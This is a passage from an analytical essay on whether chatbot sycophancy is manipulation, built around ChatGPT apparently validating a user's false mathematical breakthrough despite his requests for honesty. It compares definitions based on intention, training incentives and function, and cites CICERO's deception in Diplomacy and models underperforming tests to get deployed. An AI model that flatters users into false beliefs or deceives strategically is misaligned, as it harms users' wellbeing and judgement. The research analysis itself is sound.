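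In symbols, let π be the rule by which the agent chose its action, π̂ an alternative rule, and U the agent's utility, a number for how well things turn out by its lights. The agent intended the outcomes in a set Y if

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with the outcomes in Y fixed as they would be under π]

and no smaller set would satisfy this. E stands for the average that the agent expects, given its own beliefs. The requirement that the set be as small as possible deals with mixed motives. Alice might give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to save tax, when no single one of these would be enough to make her give. If she could have all three without giving, she would be just as happy to keep her money, so she intends all three. Donating also puts her on the charity's mailing list, but this makes no difference to the comparison and drops out of the set. Means to an end do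 count. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans, because it would skip that step if it were sure to have them anyway.

In Brooks's case, we compare praising his theory with assessing it soberly, assuming he would end up equally convinced either way. If the model seeks his approval, and he approves of praise because of how it feels, praise is still the better choice, so the model did not intend his conviction, as in the example of Alice's car. If he approves because he is convinced, praise no longer has an advantage, so the model intended his conviction as a means to approval. If feeling and conviction both contribute, the model might intend them together, as Alice does with her reasons for giving. If the model does not represent any outcome as better than another, there is nothing to compare, and the model has no intention under this definition.

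It therefore matters whether the chatbot gained approval by convincing people. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the outcome lies on a causal path from the agent's decision to its utility. Training can give a system an incentive to control the outcome only if the same condition holds. But such an incentive means only that controlling the outcome would increase the system's utility. Whether the system intended the outcome depends on why it actually acted.

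### Reading intention from behaviour

A language model's reasons are hard to inspect, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of the test. The tester fixes the outcome in the world and checks whether the agent then behaves differently. If it does, it intended the outcome. They prove that the two versions give the same result for an agent that always finds the best available behaviour and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so.

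They illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin while avoiding obstacles. One AI agent learned to play on levels that always had the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, it carried on to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many places, stopped heading for the end once it had a coin in front of it, so it did intend to get the coin. The two agents would have behaved the same way on the original levels.

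Ward and colleagues then tried the test on GPT-4, an older OpenAI model than the one Brooks used. A user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told the user to call the emergency number and not to self-treat. When the user also said that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, provided the user wasn't allergic. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended to get the user to seek medical help.

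In another demonstration, GPT-4 had instructions to make the user say "banana". Asked about breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It went on hinting if the user had mentioned an apple, but if the user had already mentioned a banana, it agreed that a banana was a good choice. In a harder version, GPT-4 was also told that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It wrote out a plan to get the user to say "monkey" first, and moved on to "banana" once it had succeeded.

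The banana exchanges are better evidence of intention than the ambulance one. In the banana exchanges, GPT-4 stopped when it got the target word and did not stop for a different word. In the ambulance exchange, it changed its answer once help was coming, but advice to call for help is pointless by then, so a model that had only learned which replies suit which messages would have done the same. Ward and colleagues concede that their behavioural definition can apply to a very broad range of systems. For example, a thermostat would intend to warm the room because it stops heating when the room is warm. They think the definition fits better the more a system behaves like a rational agent, and argue that GPT-4 comes close to being one because it adapts well across many kinds of task.

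The test can also give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". The added sentence fixed the outcome that the user knows how to make C-4, and GPT-4's behaviour changed, so a naive reading of the test is that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognised this from the start, and the added sentence shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. In either case, the added sentence did more than fix the outcome.

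The same problem would arise with Brooks. To hold his conviction fixed, a tester might add the line "I am already certain that my theory is right". A sycophantic model would then have one more thing to agree with, and a cautious one might express concern about his health. Either could change its reply without having intended to convince him. Unchanged praise would be more informative, since it would suggest that convincing him was not a sufficient reason for it. In the real conversation, ChatGPT went on praising the theory as Brooks grew surer of it, whereas GPT-4 dropped the subject of bananas once it had its answer. This is only weak evidence against an aim of convincing him, because Brooks kept voicing doubts, and a model with that aim might have had to keep working at it.

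### Do chatbots have motives at all?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for intentions in a chatbot. Germani and Spitale (2026) argue in *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* that sycophants, from the Athenian accuser to the modern flatterer, have always acted for a purpose. They conclude that language models cannot be sycophants, because they have no interests, no idea of advantage and no wish for anyone's favour. Germani and Spitale would call them complacent, meaning that they fail to challenge what the user says, which requires no motive. On their reading of the GPT-4o episode, training had rewarded cheerful and supportive replies, and the model went along with users because that was the simplest way to score well.

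Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) similarly argue in *Alignment Without Understanding* that human flattery is deliberate manoeuvring, whereas a chatbot's emerges from its training data, objectives and design. They add that skilled human flatterers steer a conversation towards openings for praise, while chatbots mostly agree with opinions that users have already revealed.

If language models cannot have motives, no account of manipulation that requires an intention to influence could apply to ChatGPT. People at OpenAI might still be to blame. Germani and Spitale attribute the agency to developers, who may want users to stay comfortable and engaged, or may have trained a complacent model by accident. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a related option, calling an algorithm manipulative because its designers took too little care to prevent it from manipulating people. OpenAI released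 its April update despite some testers' misgivings, and by the time Brooks asked about pi, the company knew the update had been sycophantic.

Germani and Spitale's argument from training proves less than they suggest. The rewards that shaped a model's replies explain where a tendency came from but not how it works. A habit of agreeing and an internally represented aim of getting approval would both be simple ways to get a high score, but only the habit is complacent in Germani and Spitale's sense.

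Intention also doesn't have to involve interests or feelings. The philosopher Michael Bratman characterised it by its role in how an agent acts. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarises his account: an agent that intends something has to work out how to achieve it, rules out other intentions that would get in the way, and keeps track of whether it is succeeding. GPT-4 did at least two of these things in the "monkey" exchange, when it worked out an intermediate step and then noticed that it had completed it. Its written reasoning may not reflect how it really chose its words, but its behaviour also changed at the right moment. Although GPT-4 had no interest in bananas, its behaviour is hard to reconcile with Germani and Spitale's claim that language models never do one thing in order to achieve another.

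Other researchers doubt that chatbots meet even a functional standard. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) points out that philosophers such as Bratman distinguish intentions from mere objectives by commitment, since someone who forms an intention becomes bound to certain actions and outcomes. Chatbots turn a learned reward into approximately optimal choices, which need not involve any commitment. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the kinds of agency people attribute to them. These are reasons for caution about attributing intentions to a given chatbot, but they don't show that training could never produce something that plays the role of an intention.

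If ChatGPT had a functional intention to convince Brooks, it would have looked for ways to persuade him, avoided replies that might weaken his belief, and changed its approach when he wavered. Its long rebuttal of his brother could be a sign of that intention, but Brooks wanted to hear that his brother was wrong, so a model that merely agreed with him could have written it too.

Carroll and colleagues use "intent" in a similarly functional way. They stress that they make no claim about whether AI systems have minds or moral status, and that designers remain responsible for what their systems do. This answers one of Germani and Spitale's worries, that talk of a model's character could misdirect blame.

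### Accidents during training

Carroll and colleagues also have a practical reason for keeping intent in the definition of manipulation. They think that without it, a chance action during training could make a system a manipulator, even if the definition required the behaviour to be covert, harmful and favoured by the training objective. They also see a drawback in requiring intent, because researchers do not agree on how to measure it or how much of it should count. The law varies on a similar question, since manipulating a financial market requires intent in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

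The argument from accidents has little bearing on Brooks's case, because ChatGPT agreed with him far too consistently for that to be chance. Carroll and colleagues want to separate chance behaviour from behaviour that is both systematic and deliberate, but a habit of flattery can be systematic without being deliberate. A definition could exclude accidents by requiring the behaviour to be reliable, whether or not the system is aiming at anything.

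## Is it enough that training rewarded the influence?

One way to tell a system's habits from accidents is to ask whether they benefit the system. *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021), a paper from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, uses this idea to define manipulation by language models. Its definition requires that the influence benefit the system, which can simply mean a higher reward in training, but does not require intention. On such a definition, a chatbot with no aims can manipulate people if training rewarded the influence and the influence worked by improper means.

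### Benefit in place of intention

Kenton and colleagues call a language agent's communication manipulative if it meets these conditions:

- A person registers something from the agent.
- The person responds in a way that benefits the agent.
- The response results from at least one of three causes: something bypassed the person's rational deliberation, the person adopted a faulty mental state, or the person was under pressure because the agent would impose a cost for not doing what it says.

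The last condition offers alternatives because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and each of their theories has problems. Theories that treat manipulation as trickery, such as Noggle's, do not easily cover charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. Theories that treat it as pressure leave out much of the trickery. Theories that treat it as bypassing reason need a definition of bypassing, and may wrongly count graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking as manipulation. Kenton and colleagues allow any of the three to meet the condition. Their examples include an agent that gets its way by paying compliments, one that makes people doubt their own judgement so that they rely on its advice, and one that threatens to stop talking to them.

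Brooks clearly registered ChatGPT's praise, and he adopted a faulty mental state when he came to believe that he had founded a new branch of mathematics. It is harder to say whether his response benefited ChatGPT. Kenton and colleagues suggest defining benefit by either the base objective or the mesa-objective. The base objective is the quantity that developers train the system to increase. By that standard, ChatGPT benefited if Brooks responded in ways that its training had scored highly, even though a deployed chatbot collects no reward. The mesa-objective is one that the model has learned to pursue, which researchers would infer from its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. Using it comes close to requiring that the model represent an aim. The base objective better fits the definition's purpose, which is to identify manipulation without attributing intentions to AI systems.

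The wording also requires the beneficial response to *result from* the faulty mental state. If Brooks would have liked the praise just as much without believing it, his false belief contributed nothing to the benefit, and the requirement isn't met. However, Noggle's account of trickery, which Kenton and colleagues draw on, covers faulty emotions as well as faulty beliefs. If Brooks's pleasure was far greater than his theory merited, it might count as a faulty mental state too. ChatGPT's flattery would then be manipulative because of how it made him feel, whatever it did to his beliefs.

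### Deception without a deceiver's intentions

The idea of replacing intention with benefit comes from biology. Female *Photuris* fireflies imitate the mating flashes of another genus and eat the males that respond. Artiga and Paternotte (2017) use this example in *Deception* to show that animals can deceive without sophisticated beliefs or intentions. Biologists therefore need a definition that applies to fireflies but still separates deception from error.

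In *The Evolution of Animal Communication*, Searcy and Nowicki (2005) start with alarm calls, which animals usually give when a predator is near and which make their neighbours flee. If an animal calls when there is no predator and the others flee anyway, the call has misled them, but the caller may only have made a mistake. Searcy and Nowicki count the call as deception if the caller benefits from the others' response. By benefit they mean a gain in fitness, the representation of the caller's genes in later generations. They call this "functional deception", as opposed to intentional deception, which requires an intention to cause a false belief. They argue that the harms and benefits of a false alarm should be the same whether or not the caller can form an intention.

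Kenton and colleagues adapt this definition of deception to AI by replacing fitness with the training objective, and they define manipulation in a similar way. Unlike Searcy and Nowicki, they count withholding a signal as deception. Searcy and Nowicki exclude it because animals that are fighting or courting can't expect each other to cooperate, whereas people do want AI systems to cooperate with them. Kenton and colleagues also think that benefit is easier to establish for an AI system than for an animal, since developers choose the objective and can measure it. This suggests a remedy, because developers can change what a system gains from even if they never eliminate every error. More recent work often follows the same approach. For example, *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) adopts a functional definition because researchers have not settled whether it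 is useful to attribute intentions to language models.

Artiga and Paternotte object to the benefit condition because a lie that helps the listener and harms the liar is still deception. They propose to replace benefit with function. The heart's function is to pump blood, even though it also makes a thumping noise, because only the pumping explains why animals have hearts. On this account, a trait is deceptive if it exists because it misinforms others and it does misinform them. A monkey that gives a false alarm by mistake isn't deceiving anyone, because alarm calls exist for the true information they usually carry.

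Their proposal applies quite well to chatbots. If a model habitually praises people because praise scored well in training, we can ask why it scored well. If raters liked how the praise felt, any false beliefs it causes are a side effect, like the noise a heart makes. If praise scored well because it convinced people, convincing people is part of its function, whether or not the model represents this. The proposal also handles accidents better than the benefit condition does. A single random error that happened to raise the reward would satisfy Kenton and colleagues' condition, but it would have no history of selection.

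*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar definition of deception: the systematic inducement of false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. It also avoids the question of whether AI systems literally have beliefs and goals. Its clearest example is CICERO, a program Meta built to play *Diplomacy*, a board game about alliances. Playing as France, CICERO induced a false belief in England as a means to winning the game. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then promised England that it would defend England there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack.

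Park and colleagues also count sycophancy as deception, but here their definition is less clear. They explain the definition more loosely, as a regular pattern of behaviour that tends to create false beliefs and results from optimising for something other than truth. ChatGPT's flattery of Brooks fits that explanation even if his false belief did nothing to earn approval, but it fits the stricter phrase "as a means" only if the belief helped. Another of their examples has the same problem. Some language models repeat the myth that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis because they learned to imitate human text, and the imitation scores equally well whether or not anybody believes the myth.

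### Drawing the path from reply to reward

Telling a means from a by-product requires tracing how a system's behaviour leads to its reward. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) does this with causal influence diagrams. Such a diagram shows an agent's decision, the things the decision affects and the agent's utility, which is the quantity it tries to maximise or that its developers train it to raise. An arrow from one item to another means that the first directly influences the second.

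The main example is an algorithm that chooses which posts to show a website's user and earns utility from clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because people click on things that interest them. They can also affect clicks indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. For instance, a more emotional user may be easier to predict, so the algorithm might gain clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions.

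Everitt and colleagues say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive on some variable X if the agent's influence on X makes a difference to its utility. To check this, suppose that the agent makes its best decision, but X takes the value it would have had under some other decision, d. Everything that does not depend on X stays as it was. There is an incentive on X if, for every optimal way of choosing,

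E[U, with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

where E and U again stand for expected value and utility. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it contains the kind of path that intention also requires, from the decision through X to the utility. The incentive excludes side effects. If every optimal choice of posts happened to polarise users, but polarisation had no effect on clicks, the algorithm would have no incentive to polarise anyone.

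### A delusion as by-product and as means

Suppose a user announces a great discovery, and a chatbot can either validate it or question it. Let F be the probability that the user feels supported and B the probability that the user's delusion deepens. In this example, which uses invented numbers, F is 0.9 and B is 0.7 if the chatbot validates the discovery, and F is 0.4 and B is 0.2 if it questions the discovery.

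First, suppose users approve of a reply exactly when it makes them feel supported, so the probability of approval equals F. Validation then earns approval with probability 0.9 and questioning with probability 0.4, so training will favour validation. If the delusion were going to deepen just as much whatever the chatbot wrote, so that B was 0.7 either way, questioning would still earn only 0.4. The deepening is a by-product because it does nothing to earn approval.

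Next, suppose that approval also depends on belief, perhaps because people who become convinced of their discovery are more grateful:

approval = 0.3 + 0.2F + 0.5B

Validation now earns 0.3 + 0.18 + 0.35 = 0.83, and questioning earns 0.3 + 0.08 + 0.10 = 0.48. The table shows what happens when we hold F or B at the level validation would produce.

| Reply | Approval depends only on F | Approval depends on F and B |
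|---|---|---|
| Validate | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Question | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Question, with B held at 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.73 |
| Question, with F held at 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Question, with both held | 0.90 | 0.83 |

In the right-hand column, questioning matches validation only when F and B are both held fixed. By Ward and colleagues' test of intention, a chatbot that chose its replies to win approval would intend both outcomes together, as means to that approval. Everitt and colleagues' calculation also shows an incentive. If the chatbot validates the discovery but B is set to the value it would have had after questioning, approval falls from 0.83 to 0.58. When approval depends only on F, the same change leaves approval at 0.90.

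In both cases, the user's delusion has a 70% chance of deepening after validation. But if we consider only the user's beliefs and set aside any faulty emotions, Kenton and colleagues' definition applies only where approval depends partly on B. People who care mainly about the effect on users may find this distinction hard to accept, but it matters for predicting what more training will do. If approval depends on belief, further training could favour replies that are more convincing but no more pleasant, whereas there is no reason to expect this if approval depends only on feeling supported.

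### One rating or a long relationship

When a paid rater compares two replies to someone else's message, the score can depend on what the rater believes but not on what the sender later comes to believe. Carroll and colleagues mention that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, possibly because an authoritative tone leads raters to approve of wrong answers. Training on such ratings could therefore reward a model for convincing raters. If so, the habit Brooks encountered would have been reinforced by its effect on other people.

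When users rate replies to their own messages, they may click thumbs-up because they find a reply convincing. A belief that forms while they read can therefore be a means to approval, but one that builds up over the next three weeks comes too late to affect that click.

Whether it can affect the reward at all depends on how far ahead the training looks. Reinforcement learning usually trains a system to maximise a sum of present and future rewards,

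r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where γ, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much later rewards count. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, study training that sets γ to 0, so that each action earns credit only for its own immediate reward. An overseer can add to that reward an estimate of how useful the action will be later, but must not base it on what actually happens. Using causal influence diagrams, they prove that this removes the incentive to control later situations and later rewards, which ordinary reinforcement learning creates. It does not prevent sycophancy, because a single flattering reply can earn a high score straight away. It also leaves an incentive to mislead the overseer about how well an action will turn out.

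In an extended version of the invented example, approval of the current reply again depends only on F, but a user whose delusion has deepened approves of the chatbot's next reply with probability 0.9, and any other user with probability 0.5. The expected approval of the next reply is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78 after validation and 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58 after questioning. If γ is 0, these later approvals don't count, and the delusion is a by-product. If γ is 1, validation earns 1.68 in total and questioning 0.98, and the user's belief accounts for 0.20 of the 0.70 difference. The delusion is then a means to approval, even though users respond to each reply exactly as they do when γ is 0.

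Training on retention, meaning whether users come back, would probably have this second structure. Someone who thinks he is about to break the world's encryption has a strong reason to open the chatbot again tomorrow. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about recommendation algorithms, which can't get anyone addicted in a single step but might do so over many. They add that a company can create this kind of pressure without reinforcement learning if it repeatedly adjusts and retrains a system and keeps whatever raises its profits. OpenAI made a similar choice when it released its April update partly because the users who tried it liked it. A company that chooses between versions by how often people return can favour long-term effects on belief even if it scores every reply separately.

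The thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that OpenAI has described as a training signal for GPT-4o are closer to ratings of single replies. If they were the main source of the flattery, the growth of Brooks's conviction over three weeks was probably a by-product, although brief moments of conviction may have led earlier users to click thumbs-up. This conclusion is tentative because it depends on how OpenAI used the clicks and what else it optimised for. It could also change as models improve. Carroll and colleagues note that a system has little incentive to change people if it has little power to do so, which means the same training objective could create a stronger incentive in a more persuasive model.

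### Removing the incentive may not remove the harm

Developers can sometimes design a reward so that changes in a user's beliefs don't affect it. Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the website's algorithm for the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would have made, so that changing the user's opinions would not increase its reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) generalises this idea to any "delicate" part of the world, meaning one that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. Political beliefs may be an example. The paper's method calculates the reward as though the delicate part had developed as it would after some default action.

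In the invented example, we could take questioning as the default action and apply this method to the formula that includes belief. B would stay at 0.2 in the calculation, whatever the chatbot wrote. The chatbot would no longer have any incentive to deepen the delusion. But validation would score 0.58 and questioning 0.48, so the chatbot would still validate the discovery, and the delusion would still have a 70% chance of deepening.

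Farquhar, Carey and Everitt acknowledge that side effects like this can persist. Their method makes a system safe only if the delicate part of the world is stable, so that influence not directed at it is unlikely to do harm. They suggest that people's political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically when others try to influence them. If ChatGPT's effect on Brooks was a by-product, his beliefs were not stable in this sense. Under an incentive-based definition, ChatGPT would then not have manipulated his beliefs, but its developers would still have a serious problem to fix.

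### Influence that pays without being the aim

Intention depends on why a model acts, so an incentive doesn't show that the model intends anything. Suppose a company trains a chatbot with the formula that includes belief. One model might learn to predict how convinced each user will be and choose its reply accordingly. Another might learn to praise any user who announces a discovery. In the example, both models validate the discovery and earn 0.83, so training doesn't favor either one. Users' beliefs increased the reward for the second model's habit, but the model needn't represent those beliefs.

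*Path-Specific Objectives* nevertheless treats influence as intentional if the agent has an incentive for it. This criterion is practical because researchers can apply it without knowing how a model works inside. But it would attribute an intention to the model that praises by reflex.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adapts a more useful distinction from research on animals, which separates passive deception, such as a stick insect's camouflage, from conditioned deception and from complex or tactical deception. If a dog won't give up a misleading strategy, the paper takes this as suggestive evidence that the behaviour is conditioned. A chatbot that flatters by reflex would also fit this category. The paper is mainly about tactical deception, such as a model deliberately doing badly in a test because it reasons that this will get it deployed. Functional definitions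 group conditioned and tactical deception together. This does little harm if the aim is to protect users from flattery, but it discards information that would help predict how a model will behave in a new situation.

*Epistemic Traps* suggests one way a model could ignore users' beliefs. In one experiment, researchers tell a language model to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" by either agreeing with the user or correcting them, and show it which choices have earned points so far. According to the paper, training has already led such models to conflate satisfaction with agreement. If so, a model could agree because it treats agreement as success, without working out what the user will feel or believe. But this is an interpretation of the model's behaviour, and the experiment gives the model an explicit goal that an ordinary chatbot may not have.

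A model can also manipulate people without an incentive to do so. Carroll and colleagues give the extreme case of an untrained system with random settings, which could in principle behave manipulatively by chance. More realistically, a language model trained to predict text may learn to imitate the manipulative dialogue in novels and on websites. That training rewards it for predicting the words correctly, regardless of how anyone responds to them. If the model later repeated a con artist's script and a user fell for it, Kenton and colleagues' definition would not count this as manipulation unless the user's response happened to benefit the model. Many people would say the user had still been manipulated.

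Carroll and colleagues conclude that incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation. They are not sufficient because a system may never act on them, which is a problem for anyone who infers manipulation from a training objective alone. This problem doesn't affect Kenton and colleagues, whose definition requires a person to have responded. Carroll and colleagues still expect training incentives to cause a significant share of manipulative behaviour in practice, so these incentives would be worth looking for even if manipulation can arise in other ways.

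### The diagram depends on who draws it

The invented example treats feeling supported and becoming convinced as separate effects of a reply, but one may depend on the other. Many people enjoy a compliment only if they at least half believe it. If belief produces part of the feeling of support, the diagram needs an arrow from B to F. The reply then leads to approval through belief and feeling, even when approval depends directly on F alone. This makes belief a means to approval rather than a by-product, although the chatbot and the reward are the same as before.

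Carroll and colleagues warn that it is often unclear what the items in a diagram should be, because nobody has a clean way to separate a person's beliefs from their preferences. An AI system might also represent the world in quite different terms from people, so its planning might not look like planning to change anybody's mind, even if that is the result. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the modeller must know the causal relationships in advance, and that diagrams do not show how strong one incentive is compared with another.

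Nor does an arrow show the direction of an incentive. Suppose that deeper delusions make users anxious and slightly less likely to approve, so that

approval = 0.3 + 0.6F − 0.1B

Validation earns 0.77 and questioning 0.52, so training still favours validation. The diagram has the same arrows as when belief raised approval, and there is still an instrumental control incentive on B. But the chatbot would earn 0.82 if it could validate the discovery while keeping B at 0.2, so the incentive is to stop the delusion from deepening. The chatbot deepens it anyway because it gains more from making the user feel supported than it loses from the deeper delusion. Training slightly penalised the delusion, though somebody who looked only at the arrows might conclude that training had rewarded it.

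Companies could test some of these assumptions by asking a sample of users how supported they felt by a reply and how far it had convinced them, then checking which answer better predicts a thumbs-up or a return visit. A correlation would be better than a guess, but it wouldn't establish causation, because enthusiastic users may be both easier to convince and more likely to give a thumbs-up.

### Fiction and good teaching

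Kenton and colleagues admit that their definition may be too broad. A joke can depend on a false belief that lasts until the punchline, and a story can play on its readers' emotions or mislead them before a twist. If readers enjoy the story and rate it highly, the chatbot benefits from having misled them. Kenton and colleagues suggest that some of these cases may no longer count if the chatbot makes clear that it is providing entertainment. They accept the remaining breadth because, for safety reasons, they would rather know about all such behaviour, including behaviour that helps the user. That is sensible for a monitoring system, which can flag harmless cases for someone to check, but less suitable for deciding whether to accuse a chatbot of manipulation, since the word usually implies that something is wrong.

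Teaching poses a different difficulty because its purpose is to change beliefs. Carroll and colleagues describe a system that learns which order of mathematics exercises most improves pupils' results. The system has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and it would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. Kenton and colleagues' definition does not count this as manipulation as long as the pupils improve by thinking the exercises through, because the system then earns its reward without using any of the improper means the definition lists.

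The list does include some ordinary teaching methods that few people would object to. It would include comparing the atom to a solar system if a tutoring program did so because pupils who take the comparison literally do better in a simple test. It would also include stopping a pupil from playing a game until the exercises are done, which is a form of pressure.

A tutoring program and a flattering chatbot may both earn their rewards by changing people's beliefs, so the incentive alone isn't enough to tell them apart. They differ in the grounds they give people for those beliefs. A pupil who has worked through a proof can check each step again, whereas Brooks had little besides ChatGPT's assurances.

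## Is it enough that the influence ignores good reasons?

Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, defines manipulation by the kind of difference that separates the tutoring program from the flatterer. On this indifference-based definition, manipulation is influence that aims to be effective, where no aim of revealing reasons to the other person explains the choice of means. Klenk's earlier paper on online manipulation gives two conditions. People act manipulatively towards you if:

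- They aim for you to do, think or feel something, and use some method to bring it about.
- They disregard whether that method reveals to you any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, says he used to call such influence "careless" but dropped the word because manipulators often plan with great care. They may even use good arguments. He borrows the example of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she thinks they will win her the election. He thinks she is still manipulating the voters, since she would switch to something else if it worked better. On Noggle's account, she probably isn't, because she isn't trying to lead anyone into a mistake.

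Klenk also uses automated A/B testing to argue that people can manipulate without intending to trick anyone. The owner of an online shop gives a program several versions of a web page. The program shows them to different visitors and keeps the one that sells most. That version may contain a "roach motel", a design that makes a subscription tiresome to cancel. The owner only wanted sales and never specifically chose that design, but under this definition still acts manipulatively, because they are indifferent to how the page gets its results.

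RLHF is like an A/B test with an enormous number of versions. It could train a chatbot to habitually praise amateur mathematics without anyone at OpenAI choosing that.

### Hidden influence and lists

Klenk arrived at this definition partly because he thinks rival definitions pick out the wrong cases. He gives examples of manipulation that isn't hidden. In one, a father who doesn't want his daughter to visit New York keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She cancels the trip out of guilt, though she may see exactly what he is doing. In another, a marketing expert approaching 30 sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows precisely why, but still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

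If manipulation had to be hidden, it would also end as soon as the victim noticed it. Klenk objects that this makes manipulation depend on how alert the victim is rather than on what the manipulator does. It also encourages governments to teach the public to spot manipulation when they should be regulating the people responsible. If Brooks noticed the influence when he called ChatGPT a "hype man", the same praise would have stopped being manipulative from then on, which seems wrong. Requiring only an attempt to hide the influence would avoid this problem but make intention a requirement again.

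Klenk also objects to lists of alternatives like that of Kenton and colleagues, because the false positives of any one entry can become false positives of the whole list. Their list includes bypassing deliberation, but people accept most testimony without deliberating, and an honest witness isn't manipulating them. A list also doesn't explain what its entries have in common, and a remedy for one entry may not work for another. For example, a warning label might protect users from a trick but not from pressure.

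### Functions in place of aims

Klenk's two conditions mention aims, which a chatbot may not have, so Klenk allows a function to take the place of an aim. When a video site suggests what to watch next, the suggestion's function is to keep people watching. The suggestion counts as manipulation if revealing reasons to watch the video is not part of its function, whether or not anybody intended this. Like Artiga and Paternotte's account of deception, Klenk's account excludes accidents without requiring intention.

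ChatGPT's praise of Brooks seems to qualify. If training favoured praise because people like it, the praise had the function of pleasing him, and it could do that whether or not his theory gave him reason to be pleased. There is some evidence that sycophantic replies leave out relevant reasons. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts, sycophantic replies were less likely than the others to mention the other person or that person's point of view.

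The definition covers what people feel as well as what they think, so ChatGPT could have manipulated Brooks without aiming to influence his beliefs. But if his conviction was a by-product of praise that served to please him, then strictly speaking ChatGPT manipulated his feelings and not his beliefs.

In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) separates manipulating from being manipulated. On this account, a person's belief or behaviour is manipulated if an injustice explains it. If a bad dream had made Othello suspect his wife, the result would have been just as tragic, but nobody would have manipulated him. Brooks's conviction could then be manipulated even if nothing aimed to produce it, provided the praise wronged him. Arguably it did, since he had repeatedly asked for an honest verdict. But a program may not be able to owe anybody honesty, in which case the wrong was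 probably OpenAI's.

### What gives a reply its function

It is unclear what gives a function to a habit that nobody designed. One candidate is the developer's purpose. Hicks, Humphries and Slater (2024) argue in *ChatGPT is bullshit* that language models are designed to give the impression of representing the world accurately, not to do so. OpenAI would presumably describe its purpose differently, and it treated the sycophancy of its April update as a fault. Relying on the developer's purpose would also miss the point of the A/B test, in which the shop's owner had no specific purpose for the roach motel.

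A reply's function might instead depend on how people use it. Brooks was using ChatGPT to find out whether his theory was sound. On this view, its replies were supposed to inform him and did so badly. The flattery would then be a malfunction, like a thermometer sticking at 37 degrees, rather than manipulation.

Klenk's definition depends on what explains the choice of means, and the best candidate is the reward that selected the behaviour. It explains why a model praises where it could have corrected. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives this view some support. He argues that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, unlike systems trained by supervised learning (which learn from examples of correct outputs), because reinforcement learning is sensitive to what an output achieves. However, the systems he describes exploit the effects of their outputs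 on what they receive next. A chatbot that gets a separate score for each reply has less opportunity to learn to do this. Its praise may have a function even if the chatbot is not an agent in his sense.

Klenk wrote in 2024 that applications like ChatGPT could not yet adjust their output towards any goal except predicting text, and he expected manipulation by the systems themselves to come later. But his paper also describes RLHF, which was already adjusting models towards what people rate highly.

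### When training also rewards accuracy

Training rewards correctness as well as approval, because raters often prefer correct answers. Klenk cites a 2022 study in which training on human feedback made a model more truthful. The reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested also favoured correct replies on most prompts. A reply may therefore function both to please and to inform.

Klenk's definitions don't settle whether a model rewarded for both approval and accuracy is manipulative. If a manipulator has to disregard reasons altogether, even a small reward for accuracy might mean the model isn't manipulating. Klenk elsewhere asks whether revealing reasons plays a decisive role in the choice of means, which is a better standard for mixed functions. Under that standard, the replies to examine are those where approval and accuracy conflict. Either reward could explain why a model praises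 a sound idea, but the reward for accuracy can't explain praise for an unsound idea unless the model has misjudged it.

Klenk suggests testing for indifference with a counterfactual. Headspace, a meditation app, sends its users reminders to be mindful. Would its designers have chosen these reminders even if they revealed no reasons for being mindful? If so, the reminders are manipulative. (The paper attaches this verdict to the opposite answer, apparently by mistake, since its own definition implies the one given here.)

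A tester could describe a sound mathematical theory and an unsound one to a chatbot in the same excited words. If the chatbot praised both equally warmly, that would suggest that a theory's merits make no difference to the praise. But a model that couldn't tell the theories apart would also praise both, so the tester would need some independent measure of what the model takes to be true.

Even a reward for accuracy isn't quite a reward for revealing reasons, because it favours correct verdicts whether or not the reply gives users reasons they can check. A verdict from a reliable source is itself a reason to believe something, but ChatGPT's verdicts on Brooks's theory were not reliable. Klenk acknowledges that his account still needs to specify what counts as revealing reasons.

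### Bullshit and how to measure it

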